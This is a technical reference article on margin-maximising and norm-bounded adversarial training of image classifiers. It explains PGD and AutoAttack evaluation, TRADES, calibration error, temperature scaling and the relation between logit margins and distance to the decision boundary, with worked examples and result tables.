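# Margin-maximising training, norm-bounded adversarial training and the confidence of robust classifiers

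## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and calibration

Margin-maximising training and norm-bounded adversarial training are two ways of making an image classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Ordinary networks classify natural images well but do badly on images that someone has deliberately altered, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. Norm-bounded adversarial training trains the network on the worst alteration within a size limit set in advance. Margin-maximising training, whose main example is the Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training of Ding and colleagues, is designed to push the boundary between classes as far as possible from each training image, up to a cap.

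Both methods change the network's accuracy under attack. They also change the probabilities it assigns to its answers, which matter when someone has to decide whether to rely on an answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. This works only if the network is often wrong when its confidence is low.

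### From scores to probabilities

For each input, the network computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Logits can be negative or run into the hundreds, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j

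Suppose a network with three classes receives a picture of a cat and computes logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come out as 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest of them, 0.665, is the network's confidence. Only the differences between logits matter here: 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities. (The gap between the true class's logit and its nearest rival's, which is 1 in this case, is the logit margin.)

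The usual measure of how bad an answer is during training is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the true class. For the cat, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If the picture had shown a frog, the same logits would have given a loss of 2.41. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.

Cross-entropy loss falls as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction as "cat", but raises the confidence to 0.867 and lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. If the picture had shown a dog, the doubling would have raised the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. When a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, few such increases remain to offset the reductions, and Guo and colleagues point out that the network can go on lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

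### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x that makes the classifier give the wrong class for x + δ. The standard definition of "small" is that some norm of δ is at most a radius ε. For an image, the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbations within the limit form a ball around x, which is a cube in the l-infinity case. The input margin of x is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

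Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard and collection of robust models, uses a perturbation radius of 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm for this dataset, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These limits come from earlier researchers, who chose them to keep the image's true class unchanged.

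An l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows each of the 3,072 values to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If all of them change by that much, the l2 length of the change is about 1.74, well over the l2 ball's radius of 0.5. Conversely, the l2 ball allows a single value to change by half the full range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. Neither ball contains the other, so results for one norm do not automatically carry over to the other.

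Finding the worst perturbation in the ball exactly is computationally out of reach for large networks, so researchers search for a bad one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual search. It starts at the image itself or at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) ]

Here L is the loss, y is the true class, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, whose sign shows which direction of change in each value raises the loss. The update moves every value by a step α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns any value that has left the ball to its edge. Despite the name projected gradient descent (PGD), the procedure ascends the gradient, because the attacker wants a high loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained their CIFAR-10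 network against seven such steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Seven steps in one direction would move a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep it within the radius. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share of examples that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. What people report in practice is the share that survives the attacks they tried, which is an upper bound on the true figure, and how close a bound depends on the attacks. The network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under an attack that takes a single large gradient step,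 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network was the same each time and only the search got better. (As a level of performance these numbers are history. The best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in March 2021 already stood at about 66.6%, on a harder test.)

A weak attack therefore flatters a defence, and for some years many published defences profited from this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed test with nothing for the user to tune, which they named AutoAttack. It runs four attacks one after another, each on the examples that the previous ones failed to break:

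- PGD with an automatic step size, climbing the cross-entropy loss
- the same search climbing a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same if someone multiplies all logits by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's outputs and no gradients

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for 13 of them it lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but the accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For one model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, Croce and colleagues got 18.5% with AutoAttack, then 7.4% when they ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one.

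### Calibration and its measurement

Robust accuracy measures how often predictions are correct, regardless of the probabilities the classifier assigns to them. A classifier is calibrated if that probability, called its confidence, matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, a prediction with confidence p should be correct with probability p.

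With finitely many predictions nobody can check this for every value of p, so the usual measure groups predictions of similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, call the most widely used measure, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

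ECE = Σ (|B(m)| / n) × | acc(B(m)) − conf(B(m)) |, with the sum running over the bins m = 1, …, M

B(m) is the set of predictions in bin m, acc its accuracy, conf its mean confidence, and n the total number of predictions. Take 200 predictions by an invented ten-class model, in three bins of equal width:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
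|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.095, or 9.5%.

The formula takes absolute values, so ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction. In the first two bins the model is right more often than its confidence implies, and in the third less often. Over all 200 predictions its mean confidence is 0.68 and its accuracy is 0.725, so it is underconfident by 0.045 on average. ECE also depends on the binning. With one bin instead of three, the same predictions would give an ECE of only 0.045, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins.

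### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to fix a miscalibrated classifier is to divide all its logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With T = 2, the cat's logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. With T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the same as in the doubling above. "Cat" has the highest probability in each case. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so every prediction stays the same, on both clean and altered images. The boundaries between classes, the input margins and the true robust accuracy are therefore unchanged.

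In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove two results that make temperature a natural measure of confidence. Raising the temperature T spreads out the probabilities in a very general sense, so it never increases confidence on any input. Temperature scaling is also the only linear transformation of the logits that leaves every prediction unchanged, up to changes that don't affect the probabilities.

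Practitioners normally choose the T that minimises cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. The best T is above 1 for an overconfident model and below 1 for an underconfident one, so it shows the direction of miscalibration, which ECE does not. Croce and colleagues instead chose T to minimise ECE, and inferred the direction in the same way. Mattei and Loureiro show that the cross-entropy has a single best T as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, which can happen by chance when the held-out set is small, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and minimising it pushes the confidence towards 1.

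For ordinary networks the correction can be large. On CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% by adjusting only the temperature T. Temperature scaling also helps in comparing models, because differences in their general level of confidence can hide other trends in calibration, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues. A uniform change of confidence cannot fix the error that remains after each model is given its best T.

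### Two meanings of "overconfident"

The literature on robust models uses "overconfident" in two senses, and confusing them creates apparent contradictions. In the first sense, a model is overconfident if its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy on the same data. The second sense concerns only the model's confidence when it is wrong. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, define over-confidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and under-confidence as the mean of one minus the confidence on correct ones. Calling their over-confidence measure "confidence on errors" avoids confusion with the first sense.

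Consider a model with 85% accuracy whose confidence averages 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its mean confidence is 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.57, which is 0.28 below its accuracy, so the model is heavily underconfident. Under the second definition, the same model has an "overconfidence" of 0.4, its average confidence on errors.

Another model with 85% accuracy might have a confidence of 0.85 on every input. It would be perfectly calibrated, though not very informative, and its confidence on errors would be 0.85, more than twice the first model's. A model can therefore be less confident on its errors than another and still be worse calibrated. A training method that lowers a network's confidence on all inputs will also lower its confidence on errors.

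Grabinski and colleagues quote an inequality that connects the two senses. It states that the confidence on errors times the error rate, minus under-confidence as they define it times the accuracy, has an absolute value no greater than the ECE. For the first model, this difference is 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.85 = −0.28, which equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so the ECE is at least 0.28. The ECE would be 0.40 if every right answer had a confidence of exactly 0.6, every wrong answer had a confidence of exactly 0.4, and the two groups fell in separate bins, because confidence and accuracy would then differ by 0.4 in each bin. From here on, "overconfident" and "underconfident" refer to mean confidence relative to accuracy.

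### The question

Temperature can raise or lower a network's confidence without moving any class boundaries, so one of two equally robust networks could be underconfident and the other overconfident. Something similar seems to have happened in practice. Among the l-infinity models for CIFAR-10 that Croce and colleagues examined, most of the robust ones were underconfident, and the only overconfident robust model was the margin-trained one of Ding and colleagues. Do margin-maximising and norm-bounded adversarial training lead to different confidence, and if so, what in the training is responsible?

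## Distance to the decision boundary and the gap between logits

A classifier's robustness depends on the distance between its inputs and the decision boundary, while its confidence depends on the gaps between its logits. Training can increase one without the other, so a confident prediction is not always hard to overturn.

For an input x with true class y, the logit margin is

m(x) = z(y) − max z(j), with the maximum over all classes j other than y

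It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary of class y is the set of inputs where it equals zero. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the input margin as the length of the shortest perturbation that takes the input to that boundary or past it:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all perturbations δ with m(x + δ) ≤ 0

The input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that results in a misclassified input, so it is zero if the network already misclassifies the input. It is a distance in pixel values and depends on the choice of norm, whereas the logit margin is the difference between two of the network's outputs. Researchers can compute the logit margin by running the network once, but they can only estimate the input margin from the shortest successful perturbation that an attack finds.

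### How the two margins come apart

Suppose a classifier assigns a single number x to class A or class B. The boundary is at x = 0, and positive numbers belong to class A. The logit margin of an input in class A is m = s·x, where s is a constant slope, and the softmax probability of the true class is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). An input at x = 2 is at distance 2 from the boundary whatever the slope. With a slope of 1, its logit margin is 2 and its probability is 0.88. With a slope of 3, its logit margin is 6 and its probability is 0.998.

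Temperature scaling changes any network's confidence without changing its decision boundary, input margins or exact robust accuracy. (Measured robust accuracy can change, because the scale of the logits affects the gradients that some attacks follow.) A difference in confidence between two networks is therefore no evidence about which has the larger input margins.

The slope can also vary within one network. Suppose it is 1 on the positive side of the boundary and 4 on the negative side. The input at x = 2 still has a logit margin of 2 and a probability of 0.88. An input at x = −1, which belongs to class B, has a logit margin of 4 and a probability of 0.98, although it is only half as far from the boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) criticises training methods that use the logit margin to identify vulnerable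 examples for this reason.

In practice, ordinary training seems to shrink the distance to the boundary while the logit margin grows. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used an attack called DeepFool to estimate the average distance to the boundary as they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The average jumped during the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the error rates on training and test images were still falling. Adversarial training made the decline much smaller. Mickisch and colleagues had no firm explanation. Overfitting doesn't explain the decline, because it would have raised the test error, and neither does a lack of capacity, because the same architectures kept larger distances under adversarial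 training. They didn't measure logit margins, but these normally grow as the cross-entropy loss falls.

### A bound from the steepness of the logits

One link between the two margins does hold. Suppose the logit margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. A perturbation that causes an error must bring the logit margin down from m(x) to zero, and a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can lower it by at most L·‖δ‖. So ‖δ‖ must be at least m(x)/L, which gives

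d(x) ≥ m(x) / L

If the logit margin m(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance, the input is at least m(x) / L from the decision boundary. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. The bound is exact when the slope is constant, so a margin of 2 with slope 1 and a margin of 6 with slope 3 both give the true distance of 2. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a version in which L limits the l2 change of the whole logit vector. The gap between two logits can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector, so the guaranteed distance becomes m(x) / (√2·L). *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives this kind of bound as a reason for margin-maximising training.

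Temperature has no effect on the guarantee. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing the logits by T divides both the logit margin and L by T, so their ratio stays the same. Confidence alone therefore guarantees nothing, because without a value for L, a probability of 0.998 is compatible with any distance from the boundary, however small.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant L of a network is NP-hard, so people normally multiply together upper bounds for the individual layers, and the product can be far too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much the guaranteed distance fell short for a network with ordinary training. Their calculated L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Using a single L for all inputs instead of a local one for each added another factor of 1.13, and the shortest perturbation that DeepFool found was 1.82 times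 the local bound on the distance. Together, these factors made the guaranteed distance roughly one eightieth of the distance at which an attack succeeded.

Even with an exact L, the bound can rank inputs incorrectly by distance from the boundary. In the example with slopes of 1 and 4, L is 4, so the bound guarantees a distance of 0.5 for the input at x = 2 and a distance of 1 for the input at x = −1. Both guarantees are true, but the input at x = 2 is farther from the boundary. The bound also holds only for the norm in which L was measured. On CIFAR-10, an l2 guarantee would have to reach 1.74 to cover every perturbation in the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255.

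The scale of the logits cancels when someone rescales a finished network, but limiting L during training affects what the network learns. *Pay attention to your loss*, a 2021 paper on networks with L fixed at 1, shows that the temperature in the training loss then controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Chiron and colleagues trained a series of networks with different limits and got the best calibration at an L of about 32. When they instead multiplied the finished logits of the network with a limit of 1, the best multiplier was about 1.85. They attributed the difference mainly to that network's much lower accuracy. In both experiments, too small a scale left the network underconfident and too large a scale left it overconfident.

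### Effective margin regularisation

Dividing the logit margin by the local slope, rather than by the steepest slope anywhere, gives a scale-free estimate of the distance that is cheap to compute. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, call it the effective margin. In a network made of piecewise linear units, each logit z(j) is a linear function of the input in the neighbourhood of x, with some gradient w(j). The effective margin is

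min over j ≠ y of [ z(y) − z(j) ] / ‖ w(y) − w(j) ‖

with the l2 norm in the denominator. Multiplying all logits by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally. The result is the exact l2 distance to the boundary if the same linear function holds all the way there, and otherwise an approximation.

Liu and Chan argue that cross-entropy loss does not make the distance to the decision boundary large. Once the network classifies an example correctly, larger weights reduce the loss without moving the boundary. As the loss approaches zero, so does its gradient, and training then does little to move the boundary further away. The usual remedy is weight decay, which penalises the squared size of all parameters. Liu and Chan's own method, effective margin regularisation (EMR), adds a penalty on the squared lengths of the gradients w(j) at the training examples. When these gradients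 must stay small, the network can reach the logit gap needed for a low loss only by increasing the distance between the example and the boundary.

They tested EMR on MNIST, using a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, and on CIFAR-10, using a network with four convolutional layers. They attacked both networks with PGD in the l-infinity norm, using 20 steps and a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, and 10 steps and a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10.

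| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Mean effective margin, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard, weight decay 0.0001 | 98.33% | 4.69% | 0.79 |
| MNIST, standard, weight decay 0.01 | 96.54% | 48.41% | 1.31 |
| MNIST, standard with EMR | 97.50% | 87.56% | 2.24 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.68% | 92.62% | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, standard, weight decay 0.0001 | 83.00% | 0.50% | 0.23 |
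| CIFAR-10, standard, weight decay 0.01 | 55.77% | 4.19% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, standard with EMR | 69.78% | 16.37% | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 63.59% | 32.58% | 1.03 |

On MNIST, EMR came close to adversarial training without using any adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it reached only half the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower than with light weight decay. Combining EMR with adversarial training helped a little, raising the robust accuracy of a much larger CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 50.31% to 52.20%.

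The margins grow with moderate weight decay and more with EMR, which fits the argument about weight norms. However, both penalties change the function the network learns as well as the scale of its logits, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The average margin can also mislead because Liu and Chan exclude misclassified images when they plot it. One of their MNIST networks, trained with a different large-margin loss and heavy weight decay, had a mean test margin of 3.21 but an accuracy of 17.83%. They left MMA training out of the comparison because it had done worse than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack.

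### Do logit margins rank inputs by distance?

Logit margins are enough to identify a network's fragile predictions, provided they rank the inputs in the same order as their distances to the decision boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the larger input margin also has the larger logit margin. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the inputs whose predictions an attacker can change within ε from the rest. For misclassified images, they measure the distance at which the prediction changes and the gap between the two largest logits, so neither margin depends on the true class.

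To test real models, the study took 19 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench, and estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images with the FAB attack. To check these estimates, it compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

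Their measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a τ of 0.28 means about 64% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. An image counts as fragile if it is within 8/255 of the boundary for the l-infinity models, or within 0.5 for the l2 models. The table's last column shows how many non-fragile images a threshold flags when it is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

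| Models | Kendall's τ | Non-fragile images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, MMA training | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, DyART | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 17 others | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 31% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 13 models | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, MMA training | 0.66 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, nine others | 0.69 to 0.80 | 6% to 19% |

Both exceptions come from methods designed to enlarge input margins. DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), by Xu and colleagues, works on the distances more directly than MMA training does. Four of the other CIFAR-10 models have lower robust accuracy than the MMA model but a τ between 0.68 and 0.77, so low robustness does not explain the MMA result. The DyART model used artificially generated images as extra training data, but so did a norm-bounded model with a τ of 0.74. The margin objective is therefore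 a plausible cause, but these are only two networks, and the l2 version of MMA training ranks images almost as well as its competitors.

Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that ranking inputs by the gap between logits works when the layers before the logits preserve distances near the boundary up to a constant factor, which would keep the slope about the same for all inputs. For the two exceptions, they trained a small additional network to estimate the ranking from the last layer before the logits. τ rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA training and from 0.43 to 0.62 for DyART. The features of these models therefore contain information about distance that is missing from the gap between their logits.

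### Correct ranking does not imply calibration

A model can rank its inputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Multiplying all logits by 3 keeps the logit margins in the same order, so τ does not change, but it raises the confidence on every input. A model with 80% accuracy and perfect ranking is overconfident by at least 0.15 if its confidence always lies between 0.95 and 1, and underconfident by at least 0.2 if its confidence always lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

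Logit margins differ greatly in scale between the models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, the threshold that catches 95% of the fragile images is a logit margin of 1.20 for one model and 11.04 for another, although in both models the logit margin ranks images well by their distance to the decision boundary (τ = 0.82 and 0.75). With ten classes, a gap of 1.20 between the two largest logits means a confidence of at most 0.77, and a gap of 11.04 means a confidence above 0.999. The model with the threshold of 11.04 was trained with the norm-bounded method of Mądry and colleagues, so large logit gaps are not limited to margin-trained models.

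Calibration also depends on whether predictions are correct, which the input margin does not measure. A wrong prediction can be far from the boundary and very hard to change. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images are closer to the boundary on average, so distance is some evidence of correctness. But a calibrated model's confidence must match how often it is right, and finding that frequency at a given distance requires labelled data.

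The l-infinity MMA model with a τ of 0.28 is the RobustBench model that Croce and colleagues found to be overconfident. Its low τ does not explain its overconfidence, because rescaling its logits could make it underconfident without changing τ.

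## Training against norm-bounded perturbations and its effect on confidence

Ordinary training rewards a network for assigning high probability to the true class of each unaltered training image. Norm-bounded adversarial training does the same with the most damaging altered version of each image that an attack can find. In a case simple enough to calculate, adversarial training makes the model underconfident on unaltered inputs.

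### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of the training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x and their classes y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that keep this loss low. If the cross-entropy stays below ln 2 (about 0.69) throughout the ball around an image, the true class always has more than half of the probability, so no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

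One step of training on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its ball and run seven-step PGD from there. The network's parameters stay fixed during the search.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

Once the parameters are updated, the perturbations are useless because they were fitted to the old ones, so the next step starts a new search. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the computation this usually requires at more than ten times that of ordinary training.

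Step 4 treats the perturbed image as a constant, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues admit that the theorem's conditions don't hold here, since common network units have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They support the method with experiments instead. The loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the searches ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. A much worse perturbation could still exist in the ball, but gradient searches are unlikely to find it.

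The search for perturbations has to be reasonably thorough. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on perturbations from a single large gradient step, the networks learned to handle those perturbations but did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD.

### TRADES

The min-max objective has no separate term for the unaltered image. TRADES, the best-known variant, adds one. Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that the robust error (the share of examples an attacker can get misclassified) is the sum of two parts. One is the ordinary error rate. The other, the boundary error, is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES has a term for each:

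min over θ of E [ L(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( p(x), p(x + δ) ) ]

The vector p(x) contains the network's probabilities for the input x, and D measures how much two such vectors differ. Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ and use the cross-entropy for D. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the form with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two vectors are equal.

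The min-max objective compares the network's output on the perturbed image with the label, while the second term of TRADES compares it with the network's output on the unaltered image. This term needs no labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. At the unaltered image, the difference between the two outputs and its gradient are both zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow. The search therefore starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

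The weight β sets the exchange rate between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from the first increases in β. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under attack by one. With a larger network and a β of 6, which became a common setting, TRADES reached 84.9% on clean images and 56.6% under the attack, compared with 47.0% under attack for the network of Mądry and colleagues. These were leading results in 2019. TRADES has since become a baseline for newer methods. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), for example,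 reports 83.0% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack for a small TRADES network.

The second term can also affect confidence. It would be zero for a network that gave every input the same probabilities, so training can reduce it by flattening the outputs. The first term has the opposite effect because it rewards high probabilities on the true class.

### What the choice of epsilon fixes

Norm-bounded adversarial training uses the same perturbation radius, ε, for every example, and this radius is chosen before training starts. Training considers all perturbations within the radius equally and ignores any outside it, even those only slightly larger. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), distinguishes minimal perturbations, whose length is the input margin, from ε-constrained ones, which have the highest loss within a given radius.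 Norm-bounded training uses only ε-constrained perturbations and doesn't measure an example's distance to the decision boundary.

People usually choose ε small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change to the image. The benchmark by Croce and colleagues uses an l-infinity radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger.

If ε is too small, the network is robust only to perturbations smaller than the ones it will face. When ε is zero, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.3. Its accuracy held up for perturbations up to that size and dropped sharply for slightly larger ones.

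If ε is too large, the task becomes impossible. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey one. That grey image then lies in the ball around every training image, and no classifier can assign it to all the classes. Zhang and colleagues construct a milder case, in which x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the true class alternates from one interval of width ε to the next. A classifier that follows these intervals makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker, so its robust error is lower.

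Something similar can happen when the radius is small enough for the data but too large for the network's capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted one fixed class for every image, although the same networks classified well after ordinary training. Larger networks avoided this but still lost accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and about eight points less with adversarial training.

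### A worked example with two Gaussians

The following calculation is this reference's own illustration of how adversarial training can affect confidence. An input is a single number x. In class A it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean +1.5 and variance 1, in class B one with mean −1.5 and variance 1, and the classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds for class A at x is

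[ (x + 1.5)² − (x − 1.5)² ] / 2 = 3x

The model is logistic with a single parameter, the slope w, and gives class A the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)). Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true probabilities, so ordinary training on unlimited data gives w = 3.

An attacker can now move each input by up to ε = 0.5. For any positive slope, the attacker increases the loss most by moving class A inputs 0.5 to the left and class B inputs 0.5 to the right. The model therefore minimises its loss on two Gaussians with means +1 and −1. The same formula gives log odds of 2x, so adversarial training produces a slope of 2.

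Both models place the decision boundary at x = 0 but differ in confidence. At x = 1 the true probability of class A is 0.953. The ordinary model gives exactly this value, while the robust model gives 0.881. Dividing the robust model's logit, 2x, by 2/3 gives the true logit, 3x, so its best temperature is 2/3, which is below 1, as for any underconfident model.

| Training | Slope | Unaltered inputs: mean confidence | Unaltered inputs: accuracy | Attacked inputs: mean confidence | Attacked inputs: accuracy |
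|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.890 | 0.841 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 2 | 0.895 | 0.933 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

The robust model is perfectly calibrated on inputs that an attack has moved half a unit towards the boundary. It is underconfident by about 0.04 on unaltered inputs, because an unaltered input at x is stronger evidence of its class than an attacked input at x. The ordinary model is calibrated on unaltered inputs and overconfident by about 0.05 on attacked ones, since no single slope is correct for both.

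The effect grows with ε. The slope is 3 − 2ε, so the best temperature is 1 − 2ε/3. When ε reaches 1.5, the attacker can move each class's centre onto the boundary, the slope falls to zero, and the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every input.

TRADES also lowers the confidence. For ε = 0.5 and β = 6, computing the solution numerically with the KL divergence gives a slope of about 1 and a probability of about 0.73 at x = 1. The penalty applies to any difference between the outputs at x and x + δ, and the easiest way for this model to reduce that difference is to flatten its slope.

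The example is highly simplified. The model is linear, so the best attack is the same for every input in a class, and symmetry keeps the boundary in place. Adversarial training therefore does not improve robustness here, and both models have an accuracy of 0.841 under attack. In a deep network, adversarial training does move the boundary, as it is meant to. The example also assumes that the distribution is known, which rules out overfitting, and that the classes overlap, so even a perfect model should not be fully confident. The result can be quite different when some setting of the model's parameters classifies the training data without error.

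Overfitting is a serious problem for real networks. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the min-max objective for 200 passes through the data. Its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 48.8% and fell to 43.2% by the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.8% over the same period. The network was improving on the perturbed training images but getting worse on perturbed images it had not seen, which is called robust overfitting.

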